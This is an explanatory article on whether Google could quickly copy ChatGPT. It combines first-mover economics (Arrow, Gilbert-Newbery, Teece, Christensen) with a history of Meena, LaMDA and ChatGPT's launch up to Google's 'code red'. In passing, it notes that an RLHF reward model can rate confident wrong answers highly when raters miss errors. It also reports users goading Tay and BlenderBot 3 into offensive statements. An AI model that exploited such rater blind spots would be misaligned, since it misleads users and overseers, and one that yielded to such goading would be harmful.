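# ChatGPT and Google: whether a large incumbent can quickly copy a first-mover chatbot

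## What copying a chatbot involves and what economic theory predicts

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary prose. The American company OpenAI released it to the public on 30 November 2022, and it became the first product of its kind to win a mass market. OpenAI was therefore the first mover, meaning the firm whose product first wins such a market, even if another firm built the technology earlier. Google, which ran the world's most used search engine, had already built comparable chatbots but kept them private. It was the incumbent, a large established firm with existing products, customers and profits that a new product may help or threaten.

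Researchers in economics and business strategy have long disagreed about how quickly an incumbent can copy a first mover. Some hold that early firms tend to keep their markets, others that large followers usually take them. Others have studied whether a profitable firm would even want to hurry. All of this research is relevant to chatbots, but this section first describes what an incumbent would have to copy.

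### How a chatbot is made

The core of a chatbot is a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) trained on very large amounts of text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs 4.6. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, lowering this penalty leads the model to pick up grammar, facts, style and a fair amount of reasoning. Training is expensive, but a company pays for it once per model.

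A model fresh from this stage continues text rather than answering questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may produce four more quiz questions. So people write examples of good answers, and engineers train the model further on those. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces several answers to the same request, human raters rank them, and engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to the rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score r, chosen so that the predicted chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher than B, that chance is about 73%. Finally, engineers train the language model to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Because the reward model learns from the raters, a confident wrong answer can score well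 if they miss the error.

Behind a chatbot's text box, software sends the model the conversation so far with each new message, which is how the chatbot keeps track of what the user said earlier. The model then runs once for every token it writes. The computing cost of producing answers is called the inference cost. Unlike the cost of training, it recurs with every question, so a free chatbot becomes more expensive to run as more people use it.

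### Three meanings of copying

A follower can train a language model whose answers are about as good as the first mover's. This takes researchers, data and a great many chips.

An incumbent can copy a chatbot by shipping a rival product, which presents different obstacles from matching the underlying model. The company has to accept the inference cost, the embarrassing answers and the legal exposure, and decide that its existing business can withstand them. A firm can match a model without releasing a product, as Google's private chatbots show, or release a product that falls short of the model it is copying.

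The incumbent can also win users, which depends heavily on distribution (reaching people through products they already have) and defaults (being the preset option). It can do this without taking users away from a rival, since people can use several chatbots at once, which economists call multihoming, at almost no cost.

The claim that Google caught up with ChatGPT in a given number of months is meaningless unless the measure is specified. Tests of answer quality show when Google's chatbot matched ChatGPT's answers, the launch date shows when Google released it, and counts of active users track its adoption.

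### What being first is worth

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), a review that much later work starts from, describes the advantages and drawbacks of early entry. Their later chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), traces the advantages to a few mechanisms. An early firm may lead in technology and keep that lead through patents, secrecy or experience. It may acquire scarce assets before others do, including a place in customers' minds. It may also benefit from switching costs, the trouble and expense buyers face in moving to another supplier. Lieberman and Montgomery added network effects in 1998, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. They see no reason to expect an advantage if none of these mechanisms is present.

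Few of the advantages on that list seemed to protect a chatbot in 2022. A user could ask a rival chatbot the same question without learning new skills or buying anything. One person's chatbot did not become more useful because a friend had it, although the company might learn from the extra conversations. Researchers had published most of the main techniques. The remaining advantages were technical lead time and the first mover's place in customers' minds, which may matter more than it seems. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of money market funds, a product that almost anyone can imitate, in which the first fund of a type took 29.2% of the market on average, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%.

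Moving first also has drawbacks. A late entrant can free-ride on the pioneer's spending, wait until it is clear what customers want, and use newer technology, while the pioneer may be slow to adapt. Imitation often costs less than the original innovation. The same chapter reports Edwin Mansfield's finding that copying a patented innovation cost about 65% as much as developing the original, and that competitors duplicated 60% of patented innovations within four years. Across 46 major product innovations, the average wait before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

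Research up to the early 1990s found that pioneers held around 30% of their markets on average. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, doubted the data because the databases left out firms that had not survived and relied on companies to describe themselves. In the largest database, 52% of firms called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used books and magazines written while each market was forming. They covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from safety razors to personal computers, and had enough information to calculate results for 36 of the categories.

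In those 36 categories, 47% of the market pioneers had failed and 11% still led. The pioneers' mean market share was 10% counting failures as zero, or 19% among survivors. Golder and Tellis found better results for early leaders, the firms with the largest share during the market's first period of rapid growth. Of these, 8% had failed and 53% still led their category, and their mean share was 28%. They had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War.

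The 8% failure rate for early leaders is probably more relevant to ChatGPT than the 47% rate for market pioneers, which people often quote as a warning to first movers. Golder and Tellis define the product pioneer as the first to have a working model and the market pioneer as the first to sell. Programs that hold typed conversations date back to the 1960s, and companies had offered them to the public well before 2022. By these definitions, OpenAI looks much more like an early leader than a market pioneer, and Google, which had a working chatbot it did not sell, was close to being a product pioneer.

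There are two reasons not to rely on that figure either. Golder and Tellis identify early leaders by their success, so a low failure rate is partly built into the definition. Whether a firm counts as a pioneer also depends on how the market is defined. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a late entrant in copiers, when it was the pioneer in plain-paper copying. Similarly, one could argue that ChatGPT opened a new market for general-purpose assistants, which would make OpenAI a pioneer.

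In 2005, Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla examined how a first mover's advantage depends on the pace of change in the technology and the market. Lieberman and Montgomery set out the four combinations. When both move slowly, as with Scotch tape, a first mover can keep its lead for a long time. When the market grows fast but the technology is stable, as with sewing machines, it can still do so if it has the marketing and factories to keep up. When the technology changes fast but the market grows slowly, as with digital cameras, being first brings very little advantage. When both move fast, as with personal computers, a quick gain is possible but a lasting one is unlikely, and staying in the market takes research, production, distribution and ample money all at once. One reason, according to a magazine account of the framework carried by the business news site Zawya (2005), is that a fast-growing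 market opens up new areas that the first firm lacks the capacity to occupy.

Chatbots clearly belong in the same category as personal computers here, even though the labels "slow" and "fast" are loose. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a study of 36 product categories, found that pioneers had lower market shares and higher failure rates where later entrants could draw on much better technology. Pioneers also did better where customers wanted variety and worse where customers cared mainly about quality. Chatbot buyers in 2022 were closer to the second group, because they mostly wanted better answers.

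### Who profits when imitation is easy

In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the Berkeley economist David Teece set out to explain why innovators often earn little from an innovation while imitators, customers and other firms benefit from it.

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* explains who profits from an invention using three factors. The first is how easily others can copy it, given the law and the nature of the knowledge. The second is whether the market has settled on a dominant design, a form of the product that most buyers accept. The third is complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to profit from the invention, such as distribution, manufacturing, service and brand. These assets matter little while designs are still changing. Once a design settles and copying is easy, they decide who profits, especially when they are specialised and hard to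 build quickly.

His main example is the CAT scanner, which EMI, a British company better known for records, brought to the United States in 1973. It was the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of x-rays. Hospitals needed training and servicing to run it, which General Electric and a smaller firm, Technicare, could provide and EMI could not. Both rivals could study the scanner once it was on sale. By 1978 Technicare had passed EMI, and General Electric soon passed Technicare. EMI's engineer shared the Nobel Prize in October 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business forced the company to sell itself.

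Google had data centres, an advertising business, a famous name, and a search box, browser and phone software that billions of people used. These assets make it comparable to General Electric only if they were scarce and specialised in Teece's sense, and some were not. A start-up can rent computing power from a cloud company and reach the public through a web address, without building a hospital sales force. In 2022 it was an open question whether distribution through existing products would decide which chatbot people used by habit. Teece notes that the owner of a real bottleneck asset can extract profits from the innovator or the imitators, so it can gain without launching a product. But Google had to release its own chatbot to win chatbot users for itself.

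### Why an incumbent might wait

An incumbent may fail to move because it misjudges a new technology. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School argued that well-run firms fail because they follow good management practice, listening to their best customers and investing where returns are highest. A disruptive technology starts out worse by the standards those customers care about and appeals at first to people on the edge of the market. Makers of 8-inch disk drives served minicomputer manufacturers, who had no use for a smaller drive with less capacity, but makers of desktop computers did. The smaller drives then improved until they were good enough for everyone, and by that time newcomers dominated the business. *Disruptive Timing*, a later paper in *Management Science*, links Christensen's idea to the attacker's choice of when to enter.

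A chatbot partly fits Christensen's pattern of disruptive innovation. It was less reliable than a page of search results and stated errors fluently, which a search company's managers and customers were likely to dislike. But Christensen's disruptive products are typically cheaper than what they replace, and a chatbot's answer cost more to produce than a page of links. Google also already knew about the technology.

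Economists have a simpler explanation that doesn't require anyone to misjudge anything. It starts from a 1962 result by Kenneth Arrow, which Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, along with the replies to it. The value of an innovation to a firm is the profit it makes with the innovation minus the profit it would make without it. A monopolist's new product partly replaces a profit it already makes, while a newcomer has no profit to replace. The incumbent therefore has a weaker incentive to launch a product that would partly displace its own profits. This is called the replacement effect.

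Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its existing product and would earn 110 in total if it also launched the new one. If no rival threatens to enter, it gains only 10 by launching. Suppose also that if an entrant launches instead, the entrant earns 30 and the incumbent's profit drops to 70. The entrant's gain from launching is then three times the incumbent's, even if the two firms have equal skill and foresight.

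Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that this leaves out the threat of entry. If the entrant will launch unless the incumbent gets there first, the incumbent earns 70 by staying put, not 100. Launching is then worth 110 − 70 = 40 to the incumbent, compared with 30 to the entrant. It is worth more to the incumbent because one firm selling both products makes more (110) than two competing firms make together (70 + 30 = 100). Jean Tirole named this gap the efficiency effect.

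Between these two cases, the incumbent's expected gain from launching rises with p, the chance of entry. The gain is 110 − [100(1 − p) + 70p], or 10 + 30p. If launching also carries a one-off cost of 25 for safety work, extra computing and bad press, it pays only when p is above one half. A firm that thinks entry unlikely will hold back a finished product for years, then rush it out with the same engineers when its estimate of p jumps. A rival's launch is about the strongest reason for that estimate to jump, so a firm can sensibly be slow before the launch and fast after it.

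An incumbent cannot pre-empt a rival that is already on the market. But the old 100 is gone whether or not the incumbent responds, so launching a copy no longer sacrifices it. The gain from launching is whatever part of the lost 30 the copy wins back, which covers the cost of 25 if the copy recovers nearly all of the 30 but not if it recovers only 10. An incumbent hurries to launch after a rival does if it expects its version to bring users back, or if it fears that the next entrant will take more.

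Other economists have disputed the pre-emption result. Salant (1982), in a comment on Gilbert and Newbery's paper, pointed out that the result assumes nobody can sell a patent. If the entrant can sell, the more efficient inventor always wins the race and pre-emptive patenting disappears. In the example, the two firms earn 100 between them as competitors and could earn 110 as a single firm, so both gain from a deal. Jennifer Reinganum's objection, which Gilbert also sets out, is that innovation is uncertain. In her model, spending raises the chance of success at each moment but does not guarantee it. If an invention makes the old product worthless, the winner gets 110 and the loser nothing, so beating the rival is worth 110 to either firm. But the incumbent still collects its 100 until someone succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry and invests less.

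The assumptions behind pre-emption also fit chatbots badly. Gilbert lists three conditions. The highest spender must be nearly sure of winning, the patent must shut out everyone else, and there must be no other way into the market. No patent covered the idea of a chatbot, and several companies were able to build one. An early launch by Google would have kept few of them out, so its gain from moving first would have been closer to Arrow's 10. The 10 is itself an assumption. Gilbert notes that a monopolist selling both an old and a new product can sometimes gain more from the new one than a newcomer would. If chat and search had increased demand for each other, the 110 might have been 140, and the reason to wait would have disappeared.

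### What the theories implied for Google in late 2022

Economic theories largely agree that Google could match the model, because knowledge spreads between firms, imitators spend less than inventors, and Google had done much of the research itself. Lieberman and Montgomery report the common advice that established firms facing a fundamentally new product should be fast followers, letting another firm prove that the market exists and then entering before that firm has consolidated its position. The strategy works only for a firm that has invested early enough in research to understand what it is copying, a condition Google met about as well as any company could. The risk they identify is entering too late.

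The theories differ on how Google would respond once a rival had released a chatbot. The arguments of Arrow and of Gilbert and Newbery suggest a long delay before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and a short one after it. Christensen's argument suggests the same delay before the launch but a slow or half-hearted response afterwards, because the customers, budgets and habits that had held the product back would remain. The months after the launch are therefore a useful test of the two accounts, though a quick release of a poor product would not fit either well.

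The theories are least settled on which company would win the users. Teece's account favours Google if its distribution was the scarce asset. Lieberman and Montgomery's findings also mildly favour Google, because price and advertising generally affect performance more than order of entry does, which helps a late entrant with money. Google itself entered search several years after the pioneers and took the market with a better product. Suarez and Lanzolla's framework predicts that OpenAI's lead would erode, but does not predict that Google would take the lead. By contrast, Golder and Tellis found that more than half of the early leaders they studied still led their markets decades later.

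## Google's private chatbots and the launch of ChatGPT, 2017 to November 2022

Google's lead in this technology dates from 2017, when its researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind almost every large language model since. Earlier language networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, whereas a Transformer processes a whole passage at once during training, so engineers can spread the work over many chips.

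The central calculation in a Transformer is called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares i's query with the key of every token j up to and including i, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products to get a score, q_i·k_j. It gives token j a weight proportional to e^(q_i·k_j/√d), where d is the length of the lists, and adds the weighted average of the values to its record of token i. After the words "the keys to the cabinet", a trained network can put a large weight on "keys" and so predict "are" rather than "is". Google released the design openly, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT models, in which the T stands for Transformer.

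### Meena

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project. The fullest account of what followed is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from early 2023 that draws on current and former employees. The project stayed secret until January 2020, when the team published a paper on the chatbot, by then called Meena.

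*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. People judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. A bot that always answers "I don't know" makes sense most of the time but is never specific. Averaging the percentages of sensible and specific replies gave a score of 79% for Meena and 86% for people talking to each other. Mitsuku and Cleverbot, the best of the older chatbots in the comparison, scored 56% each.

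The team also found that it could predict this score from perplexity, which can be computed without human raters. Perplexity is e raised to the power of a model's average −log p penalty. Meena's best perplexity was 10.2, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Across versions of the model, perplexity explained 93% of the variation in the human ratings. Google therefore had good reason in early 2020 to expect that a larger model trained on more text would talk better.

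Meena was still a long way from a product. About a third of the test conversations with its basic version drifted into repetition, and it repeatedly told one tester that it would love to go to Japan. The fixed set of test conversations was mostly small talk, without factual questions or arithmetic. In the blog post *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) cited safety and bias challenges as the reason for not releasing a public demonstration.

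### LaMDA

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented it at the company's developer conference on 18 May 2021. He said it could "converse on any topic", according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can have eerily human-like conversations* (2021). The audience saw two recorded conversations, in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane.

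The technical paper, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, January 2022), describes a model with up to 137 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words, nearly forty times as many as it used for Meena, and half of the data was conversation from public forums. Training took about 58 days on 1,024 of Google's own chips.

They then fine-tuned it on human ratings. Paid workers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and other workers rated whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. A further 8,000 conversations, some deliberate attempts to provoke it, supplied safety ratings. The engineers trained LaMDA to predict these ratings for its own drafts. When a user writes something, the model drafts several replies, discards those with a low predicted safety rating, and sends the one with the highest value of 3 × P(sensible)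 + P(specific) + P(interesting). A reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 3.4, so it beats a more specific and interesting but less sensible reply with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, which scores 3.3.

LaMDA learned to check factual claims with a calculator, a translator and a search system before replying. In one example, its first draft described the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne as an influence on Joan Miró, but his active years ended before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, LaMDA replaced the claim with a sourced fact about her flower arranging.

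The percentages below show how each stage affected the largest model. "Grounded" is the share of replies making claims about the world that a known source supports, and "informative" is the share of all replies that make such supported claims.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Tuned for quality and safety | Also tuned to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
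| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Grounded | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 |
| Informative | 41.3 | 50.5 | 62.3 |

Increasing model size alone improved safety much less. Without fine-tuning, going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised the safety score from 84.8% to 88%. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters scored higher than the untuned 137-billion-parameter model on all six measures, and its fine-tuning data amounted to less than 0.001% of the original training data.

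The same figures also help explain Google's hesitation. About 70 of the 1,458 replies in the safety test still failed. Ordinary users would presumably see a lower rate, because the test contained provocations, but a service giving 10 million answers a day would still give 10,000 bad ones if only one in a thousand failed. Of the replies that made factual claims, more than a quarter had no known source. When a user asked LaMDA to take 18,371 apples from 184,624, it answered 164,292 (the right answer is 166,253), and when the user reworded the question, it answered six. Thoppilan and colleagues called their work a recipe that might eventually lead to production-ready versions.

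### Why Google kept its chatbots private

The Meena team wanted to release its chatbot at least in limited form, as OpenAI had done with its earlier model GPT-2. Google's leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020. Pichai had announced those principles in 2018, after employees protested a contract to help the US military identify drone targets. In *LaMDA*, the blog post that accompanied the 2021 demonstration, Google said the most important question it asked about its technologies was whether they adhered to the principles.

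Employees who worried about chatbots already had in mind Tay, a public chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of large language models and complaining about it to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. After that dispute, an offensive answer from a Google chatbot would have looked like proof that the company had ignored its own expert.

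De Freitas and Shazeer persisted, and from 2020 they looked for ways to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. Pichai personally asked the two to stay but did not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found Character Technologies, a chatbot start-up. Shazeer explained afterwards that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". He later returned to Google.

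Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, said the company considered releasing a version more widely at the May 2022 conference but dropped the idea once his claims caused controversy internally. In early June Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality, including by hiring a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, an account from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. Google later fired him, saying that his concerns had no merit. Nobody else has publicly confirmed his account of the cancelled launch, which gives his own actions a decisive role.

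Google did offer AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying LaMDA under tight limits. Pichai said that thousands of employees had already used the model and that their feedback had reduced its inaccurate answers, according to *Google invites others to join its AI Test Kitchen*, a report on the conference. Public sign-ups opened in August 2022 for small groups of American Android users. Wordtracker's *Google opens up LaMDA for testing* lists the three activities available: imagining a visit to a place, breaking a goal into smaller tasks, and having an open conversation about dogs.

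People inside and outside Google have explained its caution in different ways, and the company's public explanation was responsibility. *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that about four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Google's vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, told the Associated Press that the company did not want people to "produce stuff en masse without any controls". Because he said this before the launch, he was not making excuses for Google having fallen behind.

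Jack Krawczyk worked on Assistant and later on Google's own public chatbot. He told Kahn (2023), in *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*, that the team did not know whether users would accept confident but wrong answers, and was waiting for a sign that they would. The novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a writing tool built on LaMDA, told O'Brien that the tool was impressive at first but then disappointed "in a thousand little ways".

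Kahn adds a commercial explanation. Search brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A written answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Four former employees told him the company had become complacent and bureaucratic. Praveen Seshadri, who had also recently left Google, made a similar complaint in a blog post, saying that "a money-printing machine called 'Ads'" hid the company's other faults.

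The commercial explanation fits the refusals poorly. Executives also turned down De Freitas and Shazeer's request to open their chatbot to outside researchers, which would have taken almost no revenue from search. Fear of embarrassment explains this much better, because a few researchers with a transcript can cause a scandal. Current and former employees told the Journal that earlier controversies had left executives wary of what a public demonstration could do to Google's reputation and its search advertising. The two fears overlap, since people who stop trusting Google may also stop searching with it. A Google spokesman said the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years. The company also argued that a promising prototype is still far from something people can safely rely on every day.

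On this evidence, reputation was probably the main reason for the refusals, and LaMDA's faults made the risk to it serious. The search business better explains the lack of urgency. Given the replacement effect and the absence of a rival chatbot on the market, nobody senior at Google had much reason to argue that the risk was worth taking. Google changed its position within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch, saying it wanted testers to have its chatbot even if it was not perfect. That change doesn't show which explanation is right, because a fear of losing search users and fresh proof that people tolerate errors would both have led to the same decision.

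### How other companies' chatbots fared in 2022

Meta, the owner of Facebook, was less cautious than Google. In August 2022 it opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public. Users quickly got it to say creepy or untrue things and to criticise Meta's chief executive, according to The Verge's *Google has opened up the waitlist*. In November Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work, and withdrew the public version within days because it generated false research.

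ChatGPT, launched later the same month, also invented facts, but OpenAI never had to take it down. The contrast with Galactica is weak evidence that the public judged a big company more harshly for the same mistakes, though Google's executives could have read it that way. Meta presented Galactica as a tool for science, where false research defeats the purpose, whereas OpenAI presented ChatGPT as an experiment. ChatGPT was also better at refusing requests and more useful for ordinary tasks. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, gave a more specific reason in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). She said a single factual error became a big issue for Google and Microsoft because their products are supposed to be search engines. On that view, Google's size was less of a handicap than what people used it for.

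Nor was caution confined to large companies. Anthropic, a start-up that former OpenAI employees had founded, held back its own chatbot, Claude, in 2022.

### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

OpenAI had nearly all the parts of ChatGPT by early 2022. It had been selling developers access to GPT-3 since 2020, and in January 2022 it released InstructGPT, a version tuned with human feedback to follow instructions. OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that ChatGPT came from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with its InstructGPT data. It then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, as it had with InstructGPT.

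OpenAI's method differed from Google's in two ways. LaMDA mostly used its ratings to choose among drafts, though Google also trained it on conversations selected by its own ratings, while OpenAI used its trainers' rankings to change what the model wrote. The raters also used different criteria. Google's judged whether a reply was sensible, specific and interesting, as a good conversation partner's would be. OpenAI's judged which reply better served the person asking, which pushed the model towards being a useful assistant.

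Even ChatGPT's makers thought it was a modest advance. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Heaven that its raw abilities on standard tests were not substantially different from those of earlier models, but that it was easier to use. Jan Leike, who led work on making models do what users want, said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Liam Fedus, another researcher, said the added conversational data turned out to have a big positive effect.

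The chat window came from WebGPT, a December 2021 project that answered questions by searching the web. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), based on interviews with four of the people involved, reports that the team had doubts. Some wanted a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, while Schulman wanted to keep it general. About fifty friends and relatives tried the prototype, and Fedus remembered only about a tenth of them using it daily. The team also had reasons to wait, since GPT-4, a much stronger model, was already in development and Galactica had just failed. But some staff feared that a competitor would launch first. Schulman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pushed for an early release, and Schulman made the final decision with two weeks of November left.

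OpenAI launched ChatGPT after a ten-day sprint that began with the decision to ship it, according to Nick Turley, who came to run the product, in Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT*. People often say that OpenAI built ChatGPT in those ten days, but most of the system already existed, according to Christina Kim, a researcher on the team, and much of the sprint went into looking for safety problems. The night before the launch, the team tried ten questions and found only half of the answers acceptable, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has started a new podcast*.

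OpenAI released ChatGPT because it applied a different standard from Google's. Schulman reasoned that InstructGPT and other language models were already in use, so ChatGPT was good enough to release if it was more truthful and safer than they were. Limited tests suggested that it was. Google could have made the same argument for LaMDA by 2022, since OpenAI's models were on sale to developers. Instead, it judged LaMDA against its principles, which a chatbot that makes things up will fail to meet. OpenAI's standard is weak because it assumes the risks of existing models are acceptable and ignores the number of users. A fault that affected a few thousand developers could now reach millions of people.

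### The launch and the first users

OpenAI announced ChatGPT as a "research preview" on 30 November 2022, with a blog post and a few posts by Altman on Twitter. Its president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison 2025, a software developer's blog). In an internal poll, most staff guessed that it would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, according to The Verge. The highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, according to The Atlantic (quoted in Willison 2023). Some employees, including people in safety roles, did not know that the launch had happened.

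Traffic from Japan crashed the site within hours. By the company's own count, announced by Brockman, ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. Later totals are less certain. The Verge gives more than 30 million users after two months. The often-quoted figure of 100 million for the same period comes from outside estimates, and Teo, in *ChatGPT just turned one*, attributes it to Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. Such estimates can count one person twice, for instance on a phone and a laptop, which may explain some of the gap. Even the lower figure was about 600 times the top of the range that most of the staff had guessed.

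### What was new

Almost everything about ChatGPT was new to most people. Anyone could open a web page, type a request in ordinary language and get a usable draft, code or an explanation for free. Developers could already get similar results from OpenAI's earlier models, but only by writing software or wording their requests carefully.

Google had already invented the network design behind ChatGPT, trained a conversational model, LaMDA, similar in size to GPT-3, and learned how much a small amount of human feedback improves such a model. LaMDA could also look up facts, whereas ChatGPT had no internet access at launch. DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought, published its own dialogue model, Sparrow, in September 2022, warning that Sparrow's rules needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage", as quoted in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, an online overview of OpenAI's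 models.

It is harder to say whether LaMDA was as good as ChatGPT. Google had evaluated LaMDA on conversation, and the roles it tested in detail were Mount Everest and a music adviser. OpenAI had tuned its model on the wide range of tasks that developers brought to it. LaMDA could write simple Python, but with errors, and the published results do not show that it could draft, edit and program as readily as ChatGPT. Google therefore had a comparable underlying model, but the common claim that it already had an unreleased equivalent of ChatGPT is unproven. Google also lacked the daily feedback that OpenAI was now getting from people trying to use ChatGPT for their own work or trying to break it.

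## Google's emergency response and the launch of Bard, December 2022 to December 2023

### Forecasts in the first winter

Kahn recounts that users were calling ChatGPT "a Google killer" within hours of its launch. It answered their questions directly, whereas a search engine returned a page of links. On 2 December 2022 Darrell Etherington, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, wrote that ChatGPT came closer than anything before it to showing how a chatbot could replace a search engine, and that it "should have Google scared". On 19 December, in *The end of Google*, Wood (2022) asked investors whether the new chatbot would permanently disrupt the company.

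Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, made the most specific forecast. *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines* (Hearing, 2023) reports his view that web search was "a year or two away from total disruption", which meant by 2025, though not necessarily because of ChatGPT.

Much of the pessimism was about advertising. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a start-up with similar technology, told Grant and Metz of The New York Times that people who get a perfect answer have no reason to click on an advertisement. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of Silicon Valley, said that companies with one enormous success find it hard to follow it with something entirely different. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had once run Google's advertising and now ran a small rival search engine, saw an opportunity for competitors. Awadallah and Ramaswamy both stood to gain if investors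 agreed with them.

Other people expected Google to come through. Carpenter (2022), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution*, called the idea of start-ups replacing Google premature and thought Alphabet had plenty of time and money to beat them back. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that people use a search tool less after it fails them on something important, which counted against a chatbot that invented facts. On 12 December Brian Nowak, Morgan Stanley's lead analyst on Alphabet, wrote that language models could take some of Google's market but that he remained confident in the company because changing people's habits is a huge hurdle for any new technology. Even Sam Altman said, in a January interview excerpted by the newsletter Smoking Robot, that predictions of a giant company's end are usually wrong because people forget that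 the company can respond. By February he was calling Google's search engine "lethargic", according to Taylor (2023), in *ChatGPT creator aims jab at 'lethargic' Google*.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, took a position between the two camps in *Do Large Language Models Threaten Google?*. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is more than Wikipedia but a tiny fraction of the internet, so a model answering from memory could not replace search, but one that first looked up relevant documents and then summarised them might. Google was well placed to build such a model, but Ng thought a start-up or Microsoft's Bing might be more willing to because they had less advertising to lose. He also listed Google's defences. Its browser and phone software send people to its search engine, and because it earns more from each search than its competitors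 do, it can outbid them to be the default on other companies' products.

Only Buchheit gave a date that anyone could later check. Nearly all of these forecasts were about whether Google would keep its search business. Google could do that and still fail to win the people who had started using chatbots.

Investors were worried, though less than the headlines suggested. Alphabet's shares fell 12% in the five weeks between ChatGPT's launch and the end of 2022, but they had already been falling for most of the year, and lost 40% over the whole of it, according to RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*. Those figures imply a fall of about 4% in a typical five weeks before the launch, roughly a third of the rate after it. Some of the later drop would have happened anyway, because technology shares in general had a bad month and Google's own growth had slowed.

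### The December meeting and the "code red"

About a week after ChatGPT's launch, Google held a company-wide meeting. Employees' top-rated questions included whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA for a while. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and so was moving "more conservatively" (CNBC, reposted by Newsio, 2022). He joked that a model unsure of a fact might tell you that elephants lay the largest eggs. Pichai said that the company had a lot planned for 2023 and needed to be both bold and responsible. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, the executives feared that a chatbot's mistakes would damage people's trust in Google's other products.

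Google had been giving essentially that answer since 2020, and it held for about two more weeks. Later in December, Grant and Metz reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and, citing a memo and an audio recording, that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google reassigned people from its research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release new AI products before its developer conference in May. One executive called the effort make or break for the company. Google planned to unveil 20 new AI products in 2023 and to demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023).

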